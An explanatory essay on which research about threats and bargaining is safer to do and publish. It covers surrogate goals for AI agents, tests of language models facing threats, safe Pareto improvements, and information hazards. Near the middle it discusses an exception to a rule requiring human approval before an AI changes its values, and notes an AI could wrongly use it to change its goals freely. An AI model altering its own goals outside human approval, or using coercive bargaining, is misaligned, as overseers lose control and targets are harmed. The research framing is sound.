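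Published research can reach a model after training, when a user pastes a paper into a conversation or the model finds it through a web search. Nobody has tested whether reading a paper on coercion makes a model more likely to recommend threats. If it does, keeping the paper out of the training data would not be enough to prevent that effect.

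## Which research on threats is safer to do and to publish?

A researcher who studies threats chooses a project before she knows what the results will be or who will use them, but she can still ask who would gain from each possible result.

| Finding | Who gains most |
| --- | --- |
| How to tell which targets will give in | Threateners |
| How to make yourself unable to pay, and show it | Targets |
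| How to prove that you will keep your word | Anyone who makes promises or threats |
| How to make executed threats less destructive | Targets, and sometimes threateners too |
| How often targets refuse | It depends on the figure |

The last row is a problem for anyone planning a survey, because the results could encourage threats. Under the payoffs in the threat game, a threatener who learns that 75 percent of targets refuse will give up, but one who learns that 60 percent refuse will carry on with more confidence. The researcher can't avoid this by publishing only figures that would discourage threats, because a careful threatener would infer from her silence that the refusal rate was low enough to make threats worthwhile.

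### Skills that favour cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues point out that most of the skills needed for cooperation also help with coercion. Someone who understands what another person wants can use that knowledge to find a deal that suits them both or to work out what to threaten. Coercion can also support cooperation, since people trust contracts partly because courts punish those who break them. But Dafoe and colleagues suggest that a few abilities may favour cooperation over coercion, and researchers could concentrate on those.

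One safer topic is cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. A listener can ignore these messages if heeding them would hurt him, so better communication should rarely leave him worse off. Ignoring messages works against a liar, but a threatener who has already committed himself will carry out his threat whether or not the target listens.

Trusted mediators also look promising. A mediator could inspect a country's army and confirm that it is strong without revealing its weak point to a rival. But extortionists could use mediators too. A mediator who held a ransomware gang's key and released it on payment would remove victims' doubts about getting their files back, so more of them would pay. Research on mediators is therefore safer if it includes a way for them to refuse extortionists.

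Contracts and other commitments that several parties make together may also be safer than one-sided ones, since nobody can sign on a target's behalf. However, three countries could bind themselves by contract to blockade a fourth unless it pays them, and the fourth would not have to consent. Requiring the consent of everyone affected would prevent this, but it would also let an aggressor veto a defence pact between its neighbours.

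None of these abilities is safe in every setting. Researching them still seems a better choice than researching how to make one-sided commitments more credible, because a threatener needs something extra to misuse these abilities, such as a commitment he has already made or a mediator willing to work for him.

### How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

Some research aims to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out, rather than prevent threats. Clifton describes one such proposal by Tobias Baumann. A target lets a representative, such as an AI agent, make decisions for it, and gives the representative an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, that the target itself does not care about. This gives threateners something harmless to threaten.

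*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave the local market. She could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. But Bob has made his AI agent give equal weight to preventing the advertisements and to preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, so threatening to burn the money gives her the same chance of driving him out. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

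Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the threat game as follows.

| What happens | Target | Representative | Threatener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to either goal, and the representative gives in | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the true goal, carried out after a refusal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Threat to the surrogate goal, carried out after a refusal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the representative gives in, the threatener gets 5 whichever goal he threatened. If it refuses, he loses slightly less by having threatened the surrogate goal, so he has no reason to threaten the true one. The representative minds losing one goal as much as the other, so it gives in as often as before. When a threat is carried out, the two sides now lose a total of 1.9 instead of 12.

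Suppose 60 percent of threateners commit to threats and 60 percent of targets commit to refusing, as in the earlier example where both sides had learned about commitment. With a surrogate goal, threateners still carry out 36 threats per 100 encounters, but the target's average loss falls from 4.80 to 1.20, and the joint loss falls from 4.32 to 0.68. The threatener's average gain rises slightly, from 0.48 to 0.52. The target's remaining loss consists entirely of payments, so a surrogate goal protects the target from destruction but still leaves it open to extortion.

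### Why the design must not invite threats

A threatener has to lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal than by carrying out one against the true goal. With Clifton's figures, threats are then worth making as long as fewer than 72.5 percent of targets refuse, compared with 71.4 percent without the surrogate goal. If the threatener lost only 0.5 by carrying out the surrogate threat, threats would be worth making until 91 percent refused. More people would then make threats, and targets would give in more often.

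The representative must also respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it gave in to 40 percent of threats against the true goal but only 20 percent of threats against the surrogate, a threatener would gain 0.8 on average from the first kind and lose 0.52 from the second, so he would go back to threatening what the target really values. If the representative instead gave in more readily to surrogate threats, the target would lose more in payments.

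Clifton also mentions that threateners have to believe the representative really cares about its new goal, and an AI system's goals may be hard to see. He suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. The representative could prove that it has the surrogate goal while keeping secret how it will respond to a threat. Another difficulty is that the representative might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and so on. If a threatener lost 0.1 less by threatening each new goal than the one before, he would lose nothing by threatening the twentieth, and so nothing by threatening everyone.

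A surrogate goal also doesn't help against someone who wants to hurt the target. An angry rival may prefer running the attack advertisements to burning money, even if they cost him a little more.

### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

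Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal did not work well, but a three-step procedure worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. In a separate conversation, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In a third conversation, which did not mention surrogate goals, it decided how to respond. Keeping the conversations separate matters because a model that knows no real harm will follow might refuse more often.

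Training a model on examples worked slightly better than the three-step procedure but had more side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat, to check that the models had not come to care too much about preventing money from burning in general. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and training on examples changed them by about 9.

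This is good evidence that developers could build the behaviour, although the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. No threatener took part, so the experiment is not evidence that surrogate goals would work against a real one, who would have to believe the agent and change his threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner might also call the police or warn his customers.

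More worryingly, the researchers found while preparing the experiment that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until told not to. One such threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Research on teaching agents to ignore pointless threats would be fairly safe, since it's hard to see how it could help an extortionist.

### Agreements that help however people bargain

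Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and at least one better off, however they would have bargained without it. The parties therefore don't have to agree about what would have happened otherwise.

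Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken. In this version, the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and her a payoff of 0. She would never normally do this, because she always gets more by swerving. Before they play, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each then secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement determines what they actually do.

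| What the drivers choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that they crash, and otherwise both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better for a rational driver or which gambles are worth taking, so each should write down what he or she would have done anyway, and neither ends up worse off whatever that is.

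The drivers might never have agreed to take turns swerving, because each might expect the other to back down. They can still sign this agreement, because it favours neither of them.

Other versions of the idea need different tools. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes countries that bargain as they normally would but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, programs choose their usual actions and then replace the result with a better one if their choices clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on promises that others can check by observing what the players did. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which game other people will play, as a regulator might when setting market rules.

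Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write down. They prove that a safe improvement then exists in almost any game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. A suitable outsider could be harder to find in a nuclear crisis.

The argument assumes that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. This is plausible for a well-designed AI system, but less so for people. People's choices can change with the stakes, as they did when Indian villagers played the Ultimatum Game, so a driver who would never risk losing 9 might risk losing 2. An adviser who recommended such an agreement to two angry governments could be making the mistake that critics of idealised models fear.

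### Why a party might refuse

DiGiovanni discusses a related problem that affects rational parties too. If failure becomes less harmful to the parties, they have less reason to keep their demands modest.

Suppose a country can have 50 for certain or demand 60. If it demands 60 and the other side refuses, a real war leaves it with −40, but a simulated war leaves it with 40. The larger demand is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 10 percent with a real war, or below 50 percent with a simulated one. The agreement could therefore lead to more failed negotiations, although each would do less damage. A country that expects its rival to demand more under the agreement may refuse to sign.

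One remedy is for each side to prove that its demands do not depend on whether the other signs. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. But an agent could meet this condition and still demand too much. It might demand 60 percent of a resource from everyone because it expects most of them to sign, when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that a particular rival would not sign. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

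Agents might also insist on different safe improvements, which would leave them with a new bargaining problem. The 2024 paper on program games gives conditions under which rational agents would each choose to take part. DiGiovanni explains that these results assume, among other things, that the agents commit independently and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. He expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but he worries that early systems or their developers will accidentally rule them out.

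For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for such cases. The exception would need great care, because an AI that wrongly concluded it could not reach anyone would be free to change its goals.

Despite these problems, surrogate goals and safe improvements seem to be among the safer subjects for research on threats. They are designed to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without giving either side an advantage. The main risk is that they encourage larger demands, and researchers can study this with invented stakes before anyone relies on either method.

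### What makes a result dangerous to publish

A safe project can produce a dangerous result, so the researcher also has to decide what to release. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many kinds of information hazard, several of which apply to research on threats.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as working code for a commitment device. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without those details, so leaving out the code reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already available. Bostrom cites a 1999 al-Qaeda memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A researcher who warns loudly about a neglected method of extortion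 could likewise alert people who would use it, even if every part of the method is already in a textbook.

Bostrom also describes commitment hazards, in which learning something weakens a person's ability to commit credibly. Suppose a study showed that a widely used AI agent nearly always backed down when a target refused its demands. Extortionists who used the agent would find it harder to make credible threats, but so would a country that relied on it to deter an attack.

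In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. For defenders, they consider how much effort would go into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. They compare AI research with software security, where publishing a flaw often helps because the manufacturer can send every user a repair. Many weaknesses that AI could exploit, such as people's fear of being kidnapped, are harder to fix.

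### One result, three verdicts

Suppose a researcher proves that an AI agent can convince a stranger that it will keep a commitment, without revealing anything else about itself. Publishing the result without a defence would allow agreements worth 4 a year but also threats that do 10 a year in harm, a net loss of 6. A good defence would reduce the harm to 1, for a net gain of 3. Someone else will publish the same result in three years if she doesn't, and if she stays silent, she does no further work on it. The table gives the total gain or loss over four years. All the figures are invented.

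| What is true about defences | Publish now | Publish after one year | Stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher can build one herself in a year | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Only outsiders can build one, a year after publication | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| No defence is possible | −24 | −18 | −6 |

If a researcher who finds a threat can build the defence herself, she should wait and publish the two together. If she needs outsiders to find a defence, she should publish the threat at once, because waiting only postpones their work. If no defence is possible, she should not disclose the threat.

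Other facts could also change the verdict. If few threateners had the skill to use the theorem, so that threats did 3 units of harm a year instead of 10, she should publish immediately even if no defence were possible. If another group were about to publish next month, she would achieve very little by staying silent. If the proof applied only to commitments that both parties had to sign, she would have less reason to worry about threats, though she should still consider what two signatories could do to a third party.

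The researcher will rarely know these facts for certain, and she has a motive to be optimistic about her own paper. Telling a few trusted colleagues before publication would help with both problems, because they might know of a defence and they have less to gain from its publication.

### When several groups have the same result

Asking colleagues is especially important if other groups have made the same discovery. Suppose five groups each know a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one publishes. The most optimistic group's decision determines whether the result comes out, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

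A researcher who finds that others know her result and have kept quiet should therefore treat their silence as some evidence against publishing. This evidence is weak if they may have kept quiet just because they found the result boring.

Letting any one group veto publication creates the opposite problem. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, they will block 41 percent of harmless papers. A majority vote would make either kind of mistake less than 1 percent of the time. But this assumes the groups' errors are independent. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers may all overlook the same danger, and they would then outvote the one person who noticed it.

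### What research organisations do

The Center on Long-Term Risk now chooses projects partly by asking how they could backfire. DiGiovanni writes that its researchers want "differential progress on cooperative commitments", meaning that commitments useful for cooperation should improve faster than those useful for threats. He favours safe improvements partly because, other things being equal, they leave each side's demands unchanged. If research changed those demands, AI systems could cause conflict by demanding more or become easier to exploit by demanding less.

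The center also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements later, and to share the results with safety teams at AI companies. DiGiovanni warns that training models to avoid these mistakes could have large, harmful side effects, so the center is looking for narrow, unambiguous errors instead of changing how models bargain in general. These precautions mostly cover what to study and how to apply it. A researcher with a dangerous theorem would need other guidance on whether to publish it.

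The Center on Long-Term Risk also supports other people's work through a fund, according to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, another funder in this field, published the survey in which Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment dual-use. A funder who agrees could ask every applicant how an extortionist might use the proposed research and what a target could do about it. Researchers can change their plans more easily when they apply than after two years of work on a proof.

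### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. DiGiovanni now says an algorithm in the 2024 paper he co-wrote on program games needs reworking. The algorithm offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Because it is public, anyone thinking of using it can learn about the flaw. If a company had developed it in secret and built it into an AI system, the first outsider to notice the flaw might have been a threatener. DiGiovanni also mentions an unpublished finding that agents may not need to commit independently for the main argument to hold. He says the finding needs more checking, which outsiders can't help with until they see it.

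Keeping a method of extortion secret, even for good reasons, can also harm potential targets by hiding the simple precaution that defeats it. Researchers can often avoid this by publishing the precaution alone. "Require two people to approve any large payment" is useful advice even without a list of the threats it prevents, although people may ignore it if they don't know why it matters. Where publishing a full explanation would be dangerous, researchers could give it privately to the companies that have to act on it.

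Some defences work only if threateners know about them, so publishing the research is part of making them work. If Bob keeps his agent's surrogate goal secret, Alice will threaten to run the advertisements, and he gains nothing from it. Even if he tells her, she needs to understand the idea well enough to believe that burning her own money would put pressure on his agent. Oesterheld and colleagues had to explain surrogate goals to the language models in their prompts because the idea is not well known. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies include good explanations of safe improvements in their training data.

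## What evidence would settle the question?

A researcher deciding whether to publish must guess whether threateners would use her result and whether targets could adapt to it. Evidence could replace some of this guesswork. No single study can trace a paper's influence all the way to a war or a ransom, so it is easier to test one step at a time.

| Link | If findings about commitment do harm | If idealised models do harm | What would count against it | Where to look |
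| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Threateners' manuals contain ideas from the research | Advisers' memos contain the model's reasoning | The same ideas appear in older documents | Archives and leaked files |
| Added ability | People who know the findings make more successful threats | People who know the model predict refusals less accurately | Other people do just as well after some practice | Teaching experiments |
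| Changed behaviour | They also threaten more often | They recommend threats they would otherwise have rejected | They choose as others do, or had decided before they learned the theory | Teaching experiments and archives |
| Targets' adaptation | Threats still pay after targets learn the same findings | Opponents keep refusing and advisers keep the model | Precautions make threats unprofitable, or advisers learn from refusals | Experiments that teach both sides, and payment records |
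| Net harm | Losses from extra threats exceed gains from better agreements | Both sides together lose more than they would if the adviser had relied on a hunch | Total losses fall | Field experiments in whole communities |

It would be very reassuring to find that one step in the causal chain from research to conflict clearly fails. But whether a step fails may depend on who is making the threat. For example, we can learn little about governments from evidence that ransomware gangs ignore economics papers.

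### Teaching people about threats

In a teaching experiment, pairs of people would bargain over real money. One player in each pair could pay a small fee to bind himself to either a promise or a threat, such as destroying most of the money if the other player refused his demand. Before playing, each person would read a short, randomly assigned lesson on commitment theory, the psychology of bargaining or an unrelated topic. In some pairs only the player who could bind himself would read about commitment, in others only the other player, and in others both. The researchers would separately count threats made, threats carried out and concessions, and check whether people who had read about commitment used it mainly to threaten or to promise.

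*The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, by Ifcher and Zarghamee, reports an experiment close to this design, though it involved no explicit threats. In it, 276 students played several games for money, read one of three brief lessons on a screen and played again. One lesson taught the idealised model of self-interest, in which everyone tries to maximise their own payment. Another described how people really play, and the third explained how economists represent games on paper.

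After the lesson on the idealised model, the average offer in the Ultimatum Game fell from $8.76 to $4.70 out of $20, compared with a fall from $8.37 to $7.76 in the control group, which read the third lesson. The share of offers that responders accepted fell from 82 to 66 percent after the idealised lesson and from 87 to 85 percent in the control group. Proposers who had read the idealised lesson earned about as much on average as proposers in the control group, but their responders earned only about half as much as the control group's responders. The lesson therefore hurt the other side without helping its readers, which is good evidence for the worry about models.

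The same lesson also made responders less demanding. The smallest offer they would accept fell from $4.37 to $2.65 on average. But the computer matched players at random, so about two thirds of responders had read a different lesson than their proposer had. If everyone had read the idealised lesson, fewer offers might have been rejected. An experiment on threats should therefore control what both sides learn.

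The lesson on how people really play had almost no effect on offers, but it described students much like the ones reading it, so they probably learned little. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching bargaining psychology is harmless. A lesson on an unfamiliar opponent might change behaviour more.

Which side learns can also matter. In *Does it take two to tango?*, Zerres, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2013) had 360 people negotiate in pairs as buyer and seller. In each pair, both people, only one or neither had been trained to find deals that suit both sides. Training one side improved the results only if that side was the seller. The training worked partly because negotiators told each other more about their priorities, and its effect lasted. An experiment on threats should also test people again weeks later, because a brief lesson may wear off.

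### How many people would it take?

Suppose 30 percent of threateners in the control group make a threat. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent, using the usual 5 percent level of significance. The number of independent observations they need in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Each pair has one threatener, so a group needs 353 pairs, or 706 people. Commitment theory needs four groups: one in which neither side is taught it, one in which only the threatener is, one in which only the target is, and one in which both are. Bargaining psychology needs only three more, since the untaught group can serve for both subjects. The seven groups total 4,942 people. At the average of $18.75 a person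 that Ifcher and Zarghamee paid, payments would come to about $93,000.

Smaller effects are much more expensive to find. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take 1,372 pairs per group.

The researchers could save money by having each threatener play ten rounds against different targets. But someone who makes a threat in one round will probably make one in the next, so ten rounds provide less information than ten independent observations. If the correlation between one person's rounds were 0.3, the ten rounds would be equivalent to about 2.7 independent observations, and each group would need 131 threateners. If players also learn from each other during a session, a whole session may provide little more information than a single observation.

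### Lessons with more at stake

In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) studied a campaign in Liberia that taught people to settle disputes without going to court. The campaign trained about 15 percent of adults in 86 towns, chosen at random from 246. A year later, these towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence. People who had not attended benefited too. But extrajudicial punishment also increased, and there was weaker evidence that non-violent disagreements did too.

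This study is one of the closest existing tests of net harm. Teaching people to bargain and enforce agreements reduced violence, but it also seems to have made them more willing to punish each other. A study that measured only land disputes would have missed the punishments. People who had not attended also benefited, because knowledge spreads from those who are taught to others, so researchers should compare whole communities.

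Researchers can sometimes study the effects of education that people received for other reasons. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) found that within five years of a company appointing a chief executive with a business degree, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark, compared with companies run by other managers. Output, investment and employment did not grow any faster. They also studied cases where the previous manager had retired or died, since a company that replaces its manager for another reason may already be planning to cut wages. In a 2022 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the effect to practices and values that managers acquire in business school. If they are right, education made these managers tougher on their workers without making their companies more productive. But a business degree covers many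 subjects, so it is hard to tell whether ideas about bargaining contributed.

Yale Law School provides a cleaner comparison because it assigns first-term students to instructors at random. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) found that students whose instructors stressed economics cared more about increasing the total payoff in experimental games, while those whose instructors drew on the humanities cared more about equality. A negotiator who cares about the total has good reason to avoid threats being carried out, because that destroys value, but less reason to object to extortion that only moves money from one person to another. Teaching economics could therefore lead to fewer executed threats but more extortion.

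### Searching the archives

For past decisions, historians can look for theory in the documents that officials wrote at the time. Before opening the files, they should list which ideas are distinctive to the research and which an official could have got from experience. They would then read drafts, minutes and option papers in date order. Evidence of influence would be strong if a distinctive idea appeared soon after an official met a theorist, and the option it supported then gained support. If the idea appeared only in speeches after the decision, officials probably used it to justify what they already wanted to do. The files of officials who never met a theorist would provide a comparison.

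In *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, Weintraub (2017) reviews several new histories and writes that accidents of time, place and person cast doubt on economists' linear accounts of how their subject developed. A historian who starts with a famous theory and looks for its effects could easily write another such account, so it would be better to start with a decision and work backwards to what influenced it.

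The best evidence that formal ideas can change official decisions comes from a study of judges. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges took a two-week economics course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges' decisions before and after the course. The course often had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so chance partly determined when each judge went.

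After the course, appeal judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions and became about 15 percent more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became more likely to send convicted people to prison. Ash and colleagues also checked whether the appeal judges had simply begun to write more like professors, by measuring how much their opinions resembled law journal articles in general, and found no change.

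So a short course in a formal theory can apparently change what experienced officials do in cases that matter. But some of the analyses suggest that judges were becoming more hostile to the agencies before they took the course, and Ash and colleagues can't rule out that it only reinforced this. The effect on prison sentences was much weaker for drug crimes. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, so judges may have adopted their teachers' opinions along with the theory. An official who learned about commitment from a strategist could likewise have adopted the strategist's opinions.

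This method needs many decisions by many people. Federal judges publish thousands of opinions, but a president decides only a few times whether to bomb a country. Hostage negotiators and officials who impose sanctions might be better subjects than presidents. Researchers could also brief a randomly chosen group of them. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jonas Hjort and others told randomly chosen mayors in Brazil about the results of policy research and found that the mayors changed their beliefs and policies.

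### Looking for borrowed ideas

Threateners also leave documents, such as the leaked messages and training manuals of the Conti ransomware gang. Researchers could search these for ideas from published work and check whether each idea first appeared in them before or after publication. A sensible idea is weak evidence of borrowing, because a criminal might have thought of it independently. A paper's unusual term, or a mistake copied from its calculations, would be much stronger evidence. The search would also have to cover translations and news reports of the research, since a gang could pick up an idea without seeing the paper.

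The al-Qaeda memo on biological weapons that Bostrom cites is the kind of document to look for. The memo is evidence that publicity can draw attention to a weapon, but not that publicity helped anyone build one.

Finding no evidence that gangs used the research would be less informative than finding some. If one gang in ten used research on extortion, and researchers obtained the files of five gangs chosen at random, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five had used it. Leaks are also not random. They may come mostly from large gangs with unhappy employees, and a careful gang that reads widely may also protect its files better.

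### Training models with and without the research

Experiments on AI models can control exposure to this research more completely. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text, another on the same text without the literature on threats, and a third with that literature repeated many times. They could train a fourth with extra papers on a different part of game theory, such as auctions, to check whether any effect came from the material on threats. They would then test separately whether each model understood commitment, whether it made threats when it had something to gain, and whether it recommended them to users.

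Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI behaviour is a good template, but they trained only one model of each kind. Asking each model thousands of questions doesn't solve this, because two models trained in the same way can still behave differently. If the share of threatening answers typically varies by 3 percentage points between models trained in the same way, researchers would need six or seven models of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between kinds.

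A cheaper experiment would use a model that has already been trained. Researchers could give it a paper on coercion, a paper on auctions or nothing, and then ask it for advice on the same crises. This would test how the model's advice changes when a user supplies the research, but it could miss attitudes that a model acquires during training.

### What happened to other formal research?

Clifton proposes studying how other formal research has influenced real decisions, or failed to. He suggests looking at game theory in geopolitics, cryptography in computer security, and formal verification in software. He hopes this would help researchers decide which parts of his agenda to work on first.

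Cryptography offers an unusual comparison between secrecy and publication. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered the principle of two-key encryption in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976. The published version made secure online shopping and banking possible, and decades later ransomware gangs used it too. Because Diffie and Hellman published, GCHQ's secrecy could have delayed both uses by only a few years. The benefits seem to have far exceeded the harm, though a fair study would also have to include cryptographic results that hardly anyone used.

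A study that finds no influence five years after publication may have come too early, because research can take much longer than that to affect practice. Researchers had worked for decades on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or chip does what its designers intended, before Intel began using it much more widely. Intel did so after a flaw in how its Pentium processor divided numbers cost the company $475 million in 1994. Threateners can be slow to adopt an idea too, as the 17 years between Young and Yung's paper and CryptoLocker suggest.

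Clifton also suggests case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, which could measure what threateners gain and spend, what third parties lose and what makes a target vulnerable. These figures would show how much harm a more skilful threat could do, even if nobody could trace the skill to a paper. He is unsure how far such cases apply to advanced AI systems, and thinks they may be most relevant where people still help make the decisions.

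### What the studies would miss

The threats that matter most are rare. Suppose research doubled the chance that a military threat leads to nuclear war, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Detecting that increase with the same 80 percent power would take about 23,500 threats in each group. Sechser found 210 compellent threats in 84 years. At that rate, collecting enough for both groups would take nearly 19,000 years.

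Success is just as hard to detect. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 2 percent since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 20 percent. If research had halved the yearly risk, the chance would have been about 45 percent. Going 80 years without a nuclear war is therefore only slightly more than twice as likely if the research worked, which is weak evidence that it did.

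Experiments avoid these problems by studying smaller and more frequent conflicts, but researchers then have to judge whether the results apply to larger ones. Participants in Ifcher and Zarghamee's experiment took home at most about $46. People with more to lose might think harder before making a threat, or might be more willing to give in to one, as Indian villagers were when the Ultimatum Game was worth months of wages.

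Running a study can also spread the knowledge it is meant to test. The danger is small if participants learn only what is already in textbooks. For example, students already read about commitment races in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperative AI, and think up situations in which committing first is an advantage. An experiment with a new method of making threats credible would be riskier. To reduce the risk, researchers could invent a commitment device that works only inside the game. They could also withhold a model trained heavily on threats, and publish how many borrowed ideas they found in gangs' manuals without describing the most effective ones.

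### How should a funder decide in the meantime?

A funder cannot wait for all these results, but she can compare the harm a project might prevent with the harm it might add. In a hypothetical case, she thinks a grant for research on binding agreements between AI agents has a 10 percent chance of preventing 100 units of harm, so she expects it to prevent 10 units on average. If someone used the research to make threats, they would cause 200 units of harm. The grant is worth making only if the chance of such misuse is below 5 percent.

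Suppose she thinks the chance is 8 percent if learning about commitment makes people threaten more, and 2 percent if it doesn't. She considers the two cases equally likely. The average is 5 percent, so the expected harm avoided equals the expected harm added.

The teaching experiment could help her choose. If learning about commitment leads to more threats, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. If it doesn't, the experiment has only a 2.5 percent chance of reporting a false rise, since half of the 5 percent error rate covers false falls. After a reported rise, she should be about 97 percent confident in the higher figure and turn the grant down. After no reported rise, the higher figure is only 17 percent likely, the expected harm added falls to about 6 units, and the grant would on average prevent 4 units more harm than it caused. The experiment would report no rise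 59 percent of the time, so running it first is worth about 2.3 units of harm avoided. It would be worth less in practice, because students' behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how extortionists behave.

A funder's estimate of the benefits is as uncertain as her estimate of the risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that it might have been hard to foresee the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. It recommends asking safety-conscious colleagues for advice and erring on the side of caution, partly because decisions to carry out or publish research are often irreversible. But too much caution does harm if it stops research that would have prevented a conflict. The funder can limit this harm by paying for the work and asking for a review before publication, which leaves more time to decide whether to publish.

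She should also compare the grant with others she could make. A project on surrogate goals that avoided 6 units of harm and added 0.5 would be a better use of the same money than a project on binding agreements that avoided 10 and added 6.
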